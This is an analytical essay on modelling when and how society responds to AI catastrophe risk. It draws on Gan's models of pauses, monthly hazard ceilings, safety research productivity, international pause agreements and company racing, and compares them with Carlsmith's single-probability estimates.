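This response halves the hazard whenever it comes and always leaves a substantial risk, so a premise that society responds either adequately or inadequately can't describe it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance to an adequate response, meaning one that halves the hazard in month 15.1, and multiplies the 75% risk without a response by the remaining 40% to get 30%. The correct figure is 0.6 × 58% + 0.4 × 75%, or 65%, because the risk is still 58% when the response the forecaster calls adequate occurs.

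A response term of 65/75, or about 87%, would give the right total, since an average over response paths can include partial successes. But nobody could tell from the 87% how much an earlier response would help.

Many responses also change the pace of development, which adds another term to the sum. Gan works through a twelve-month pause at the very start, during which safety research continues at its usual rate and computing power stays constant. Operating the existing model for the extra year adds only 0.018 to cumulative hazard because that model is still fairly safe. The year's research cuts all later hazard to 36% of what it would have been, or 0.493. The total is 0.511, which corresponds to a probability of 40%. This matches the AI Futures Project's figure exactly because Gan chose the productivity of safety research to produce that result.

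### Learning first, then catching up

The AI Futures Project wants the government to cap each company's risk, at perhaps 1% a month. It also estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted, which limits how long the United States could hold back alone. Gan turns these ideas into two requirements. The hazard rate must never exceed 0.0492 a month, which is about 1.6% for each of three companies, and no level of capability may arrive more than twelve months late.

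Under one rule that can keep both promises, the developer pauses capability development for a year and uses all its computing power for safety research. By the end of the year, it has four times as much computing power, so it can repeat the original 18-month path with an eighth of its computers instead of half and keep the rest on safety research. It reaches every milestone exactly a year later than it would have without the pause.

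Whether the rule works depends on how productive safety research is. Gan defines the *productivity bound* as the lowest productivity that a regulator can't rule out. The rule keeps both promises if that bound is at least 0.69 times the fitted productivity, which is the value that reproduces the 40%. At 0.69, the rule leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

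Gan compares the 8% with the 75% risk from developing at full speed, but the 75% assumes the full fitted productivity, at which the rule leaves a risk of only 2%. With productivity at 0.69, the risk at full speed would be higher than 75%, so the comparison understates how much the rule reduces risk within the model.

The 13% loss is also unevenly distributed over time. Customers get nothing for the first 30 months, and the five-year figure looks modest because services are so much more valuable afterwards. If the full-speed period lasted 36 months instead of 18, the loss would rise to 43%. A regulator who could rule out any productivity below the fitted value could choose a version with 7.5 months of learning and some service to customers throughout the later development. This would lose 4.1% of five-year value and leave a risk of 8%. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier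 Compute* (2026) is about whether customers or capability research should give up the computing power for safety. If the computing power comes from research, customers keep their share, but the frontier advances more slowly.

No rule can satisfy both promises if productivity is below 0.57 of the fitted value. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times the ceiling, so researchers have to halve it nearly six times. At the fitted productivity, each halving takes about 2.9 months even with every computer working on safety, so reaching the ceiling takes at least 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, which is too short if research is less than 17.2/30, or about 0.57, times as productive. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results don't show whether any rule can satisfy both promises.

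### The number nobody has measured

No one has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. Gan cites an argument by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that today's models make such research far more productive than it was a few years ago, but notes that the argument doesn't give a regulator a number to rely on. The fitted value for research productivity comes entirely from the AI Futures Project's example.

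The estimated risk after a twelve-month pause depends heavily on how productive safety research is. If the research is half as productive and the full-speed risk is still 75%, the risk after the pause is 57% instead of 40%. If the research achieves nothing, the risk is 76%, slightly higher than with no pause. If the AI Futures Project had written 57% in its example, Gan's fitted productivity would have been half as large.

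Research productivity can determine whether a rule helps or harms. Gan simulates a simple way of enforcing the monthly ceiling, in which the developer slows down whenever it reaches the limit and moves the freed computing power to safety. If research is half as productive as the fitted value, this causes 25 months of delay and raises the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 82%. The total risk can rise even though the monthly hazard is lower, because the hazard lasts for many more months.

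But that calculation assumes the full-speed risk stays at 75% when research is less productive. If Gan instead keeps the dangers of the models fixed, weaker research raises the full-speed risk to 93.5%, and the ceiling lowers it to 88%. Both choices are reasonable, so anyone who reports that a ceiling on risk would help or backfire should say which one they used.

The best time for safety work depends on similar unknowns. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing down matters most late, when the danger is greatest and smarter AI can help with the research. In Gan's main scenario, a twelve-month pause that moves capability researchers' computers to safety work is most effective at the very beginning, when it cuts the risk from 75% to 15%, because the knowledge gained reduces risk from then on. If safety research became three times as productive by the end and half of early knowledge went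 out of date, the best starting date would move to month 9.2. Starting then would leave a risk of 27%, only slightly below the 30% from starting immediately.

The effect of a pause also depends on Gan's assumption about computing power. If the developer keeps acquiring computers during the pause, it later passes through the most dangerous capabilities more quickly, so a twelve-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points even if researchers learn nothing from it. Without the extra computers, such a pause should only add danger. The reduction holds only if doubling the pace of development no more than doubles the step hazard per month. If a sudden rush is disproportionately dangerous, the extra computing power could make the pause harmful.

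### Rivals who may not cooperate

The single-developer model represents the rival only as a deadline. Two companion papers model rivals directly, which changes what a response can achieve in both.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) considers two countries that agree to pause. The follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries. Since there is less to copy as the gap closes, it would need twelve months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. But both countries keep acquiring computers during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a follower that secretly resumed research would catch up. After two years, it would need only 5.7 months.

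The other country therefore has less and less time to notice and react, and needs more and more monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's example, the time available falls below about 6.9 months after 18.9 months, and monitoring then costs more than at least one country gains from the agreement. Safety research that both countries carry out and can verify extends the 18.9-month limit to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. Doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. The AI Futures Project's plan for an international pause lasts five years, longer than any of these limits.

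The exact months depend on payoffs that Gan assumes for each country, so they are weak evidence about a real treaty. The mechanism is more convincing because it depends only on growing computing power and a frozen frontier. A forecaster who gives only a 50% chance that governments sign a treaty leaves out how long it would hold.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies competing for a commercial prize. Each company gains by arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger its speed creates. When they race, the period lasts 18 months and the risk is again 75%. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, it lasts 69 months and the risk is 4.1%. Gan sets the strength of the competition to reproduce the 18-month figure. The model then produces the 69-month figure, which depends on the same assumptions about safety research as the single-developer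 model. If only one company follows the common rule, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls much less.

The paper also applies the model to an actual response, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and three other AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In the model, it doesn't slow the race, because each company gains as much as before from going faster. It could still lower the risk by increasing safety work. But even if every company had to use 25% of its computing power for safety, the risk under racing would fall only to 53.6%.

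A forecaster with a single response term would have to decide whether the accord makes an adequate response more likely, and by how much. With a model over time, the forecaster asks which quantity the accord changes. An audit that leads companies to do more safety research increases S, but it doesn't change the pace unless companies that fail the audit also have to slow down.

National rules can also have such side effects. Gan finds that when a foreign rival is racing, a monthly ceiling lowers the leading country's own risk but raises the world's, because it slows the leader late in the period and lets the rival catch up at a high level of capability.

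### The response term that remains

All these calculations show what a rule would achieve if people followed it. Gan says so for the single-developer model, and also assumes ideal measurement of hazard. The agreement model also shows when two countries would both gain by cooperating, but racing remains a stable outcome too, so the model doesn't give the probability that they cooperate.

The probability that society adopts each rule has to come from outside the model. The next table combines invented values for these probabilities with Gan's results at the fitted productivity.

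| Rule adopted | Chance of adoption (invented) | Risk under the rule | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 75% | 45% |
| A twelve-month pause at the start | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| A year of learning, then development | 10% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Total | 100% | | 57% |

The total is again an average over response paths, with a model supplying the risk on each path. The adoption column is as much a judgment as Carlsmith's 40%, but a reader can now see how much each judgment changes the total. Moving ten percentage points of probability from no rule to the pause lowers the total by 3.5 points. Halving the productivity of safety research raises it by about five points through its effect on the pause path alone.

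The two middle columns have to describe the same world. A government that waits for a frightening incident before acting won't start its pause in month 0, so its chance of acting shouldn't be paired with the 40% risk. In Gan's main scenario, a pause with extra safety research increases the risk if it begins after about month 16.7, when the current model is already dangerous and little of the later hazard remains for new knowledge to prevent. Governments might also be more likely to adopt a pause where safety research has gone well, since they would have something to spend the time on.

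In essays published in 2025, Carlsmith similarly separates how difficult the alignment problem is from how competently civilization handles it, and he divides that competence into three abilities. *Safety progress* is the ability to develop more capable AI safely, *risk evaluation* is the ability to track and forecast the danger, and *capability restraint* is the ability to hold back development when safety requires it. His 2021 estimate spread all three over several premises without separating them.

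Two of these abilities closely match parts of Gan's model. Safety progress is the growth of S, and capability restraint is control over the pace. Risk evaluation has no variable of its own, because Gan assumes that assessors know the hazard whenever a rule depends on it. That omission could matter a great deal. If a developer spends a year exactly at the ceiling of 0.0492 a month, the probability of catastrophe in that year is 45%. If the assessors had underestimated the hazard by half, the true rate would be twice the ceiling and the probability would be 69%, even though the developer had complied with the rule.

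The AI Futures Project expects companies to press assessors for favourable verdicts, and warns that governments could use subjective assessments to punish companies they dislike. It therefore considers simple limits on computing power more robust, even though a well-run cap on risk would be better. This weakness is easier to notice with Carlsmith's division than with Gan's equation. But the division doesn't include dates, so it can't show whether good risk evaluation in month 16 would come too late.

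### When one number is enough

Whether a forecaster should build such a model depends on what the estimate is for. Siu makes this point about nuclear plants, where crude assumptions that ignore timing can be good enough for some design decisions but may discourage people from preparing for accidents they could still bring under control. He also points out that conventional event trees partly account for timing, because their probabilities are informed by separate calculations of how long operators have to act. A forecaster can do the same by roughly working out a few response paths before choosing a single number.

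A single probability is sensible if the scenario is fixed. Carlsmith's 40% applies to a stated amount of damage and a stated deadline, and someone who accepts those conditions can use it without a model. If the estimate has to cover both a fast and a slow take-off, the probability should change with the scenario, and a model shows why it changes.

A single probability is also more suitable when nobody will use the estimate to compare policies. An insurer or a philosopher may want only the total risk. But a government choosing between a pause now and a pause after the next serious incident needs to know how the risk changes with the date, and a single probability doesn't include that information.

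Finally, a forecaster may have too little evidence to set the extra parameters. Besides using the AI Futures Project's judgments, Gan had to assume how quickly computing power grows, how much research speeds up as models improve, how much of the danger comes late, and how the danger divides between state and step hazard. If a forecaster would be guessing at all of these, the model will mostly turn the guesses into a total that looks more precise, and a single estimate of 40% with a wide range would be more informative.

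If policies have to be compared anyway, the calculation for a response that halves the hazard is a reasonable compromise. Beyond a no-response estimate, it requires judging only how much of the hazard will have passed when the response takes effect and what fraction of the rest the response will remove. A forecaster who is unsure about either can try several values and see whether the same policy still ranks first.
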